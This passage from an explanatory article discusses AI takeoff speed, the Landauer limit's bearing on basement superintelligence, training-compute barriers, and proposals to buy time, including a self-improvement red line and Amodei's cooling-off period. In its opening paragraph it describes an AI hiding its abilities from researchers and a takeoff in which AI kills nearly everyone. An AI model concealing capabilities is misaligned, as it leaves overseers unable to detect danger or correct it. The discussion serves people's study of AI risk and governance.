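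Slow progress also doesn't guarantee that anyone will react. Noosphere89 expected people to extrapolate in straight lines, miss the early part of an exponential curve, and never get a clear alarm. Researchers can learn from experiments only about failures they can see, so if an AI hides its abilities, the extra years could pass without researchers discovering the danger. One commenter thought Yudkowsky now expects the steepest part of takeoff to come after AI has killed nearly everyone. On that view, an AI only modestly more capable than people might already be too dangerous to learn from, and a slow takeoff would offer much less protection.

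The kind of takeoff also affects what researchers should work on. The commenters on Cannell's post who expected a takeoff lasting months thought that teams of people and AI systems would drive it. They thought these teams would know what they were doing and could agree to stop and think before using a discovery that might make progress much faster. Another commenter pointed out that a way to give one all-powerful system the right goal might not help keep such a large group of AI systems safe, because the two problems are different. Cannell mainly hopes that developers will test new AI systems inside simulated worlds, as countries now test nuclear weapons on computers, but he saw little sign of them agreeing to do it.

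### Superintelligence at home

Noosphere89 also inferred from the Landauer limit that ordinary people would have human-level AI but not superintelligence, and that a rogue individual building one in a basement was "entirely impossible". The physics doesn't support this. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a home computer using one kilowatt could match about ten brains in 8-bit operations with today's best chips, about 1,200 with the best possible CMOS chips, and about 30 million at Forethought's Landauer limit. Memory would keep real performance below these figures, but thermodynamics would still easily allow a superintelligence in a basement.

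The computation needed for training is a much better barrier at present. The home computer with today's chips would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Running a finished model takes far less computation, so the barrier offers little protection if someone steals a powerful model or its developer publishes it. Better software would weaken the barrier further. Control over large data centres and finished models therefore matters more to governments than the Landauer limit, though the effect of that control may not last.

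### Buying time by agreement

If physics doesn't slow AI down enough for people to learn from failures, companies and governments would have to slow it down themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has reprinted a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

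*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes an older proposal for a red line, in which scientists from several countries said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper adds that nobody has made clear what would count as meaningful approval. Google DeepMind's figures show why defining it is difficult. People were still involved in most of the work, but a person who gives two instructions and accepts the result has arguably approved it without understanding it.

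On 30 November, Amodei made a more specific proposal. He asked the US Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which the company could not use that model to develop the next one. Unlike Landauer's limit, this would restrict speed directly, by setting a minimum time between model generations. If training took three months, each round would take at least five or six months, allowing about two rounds a year. With a 50% gain per round, ability would rise 2.25-fold in a year, compared with a billionfold for the weekly rounds in the earlier example. However, a company could still use its older models for research, and a US law would not bind developers in other countries.
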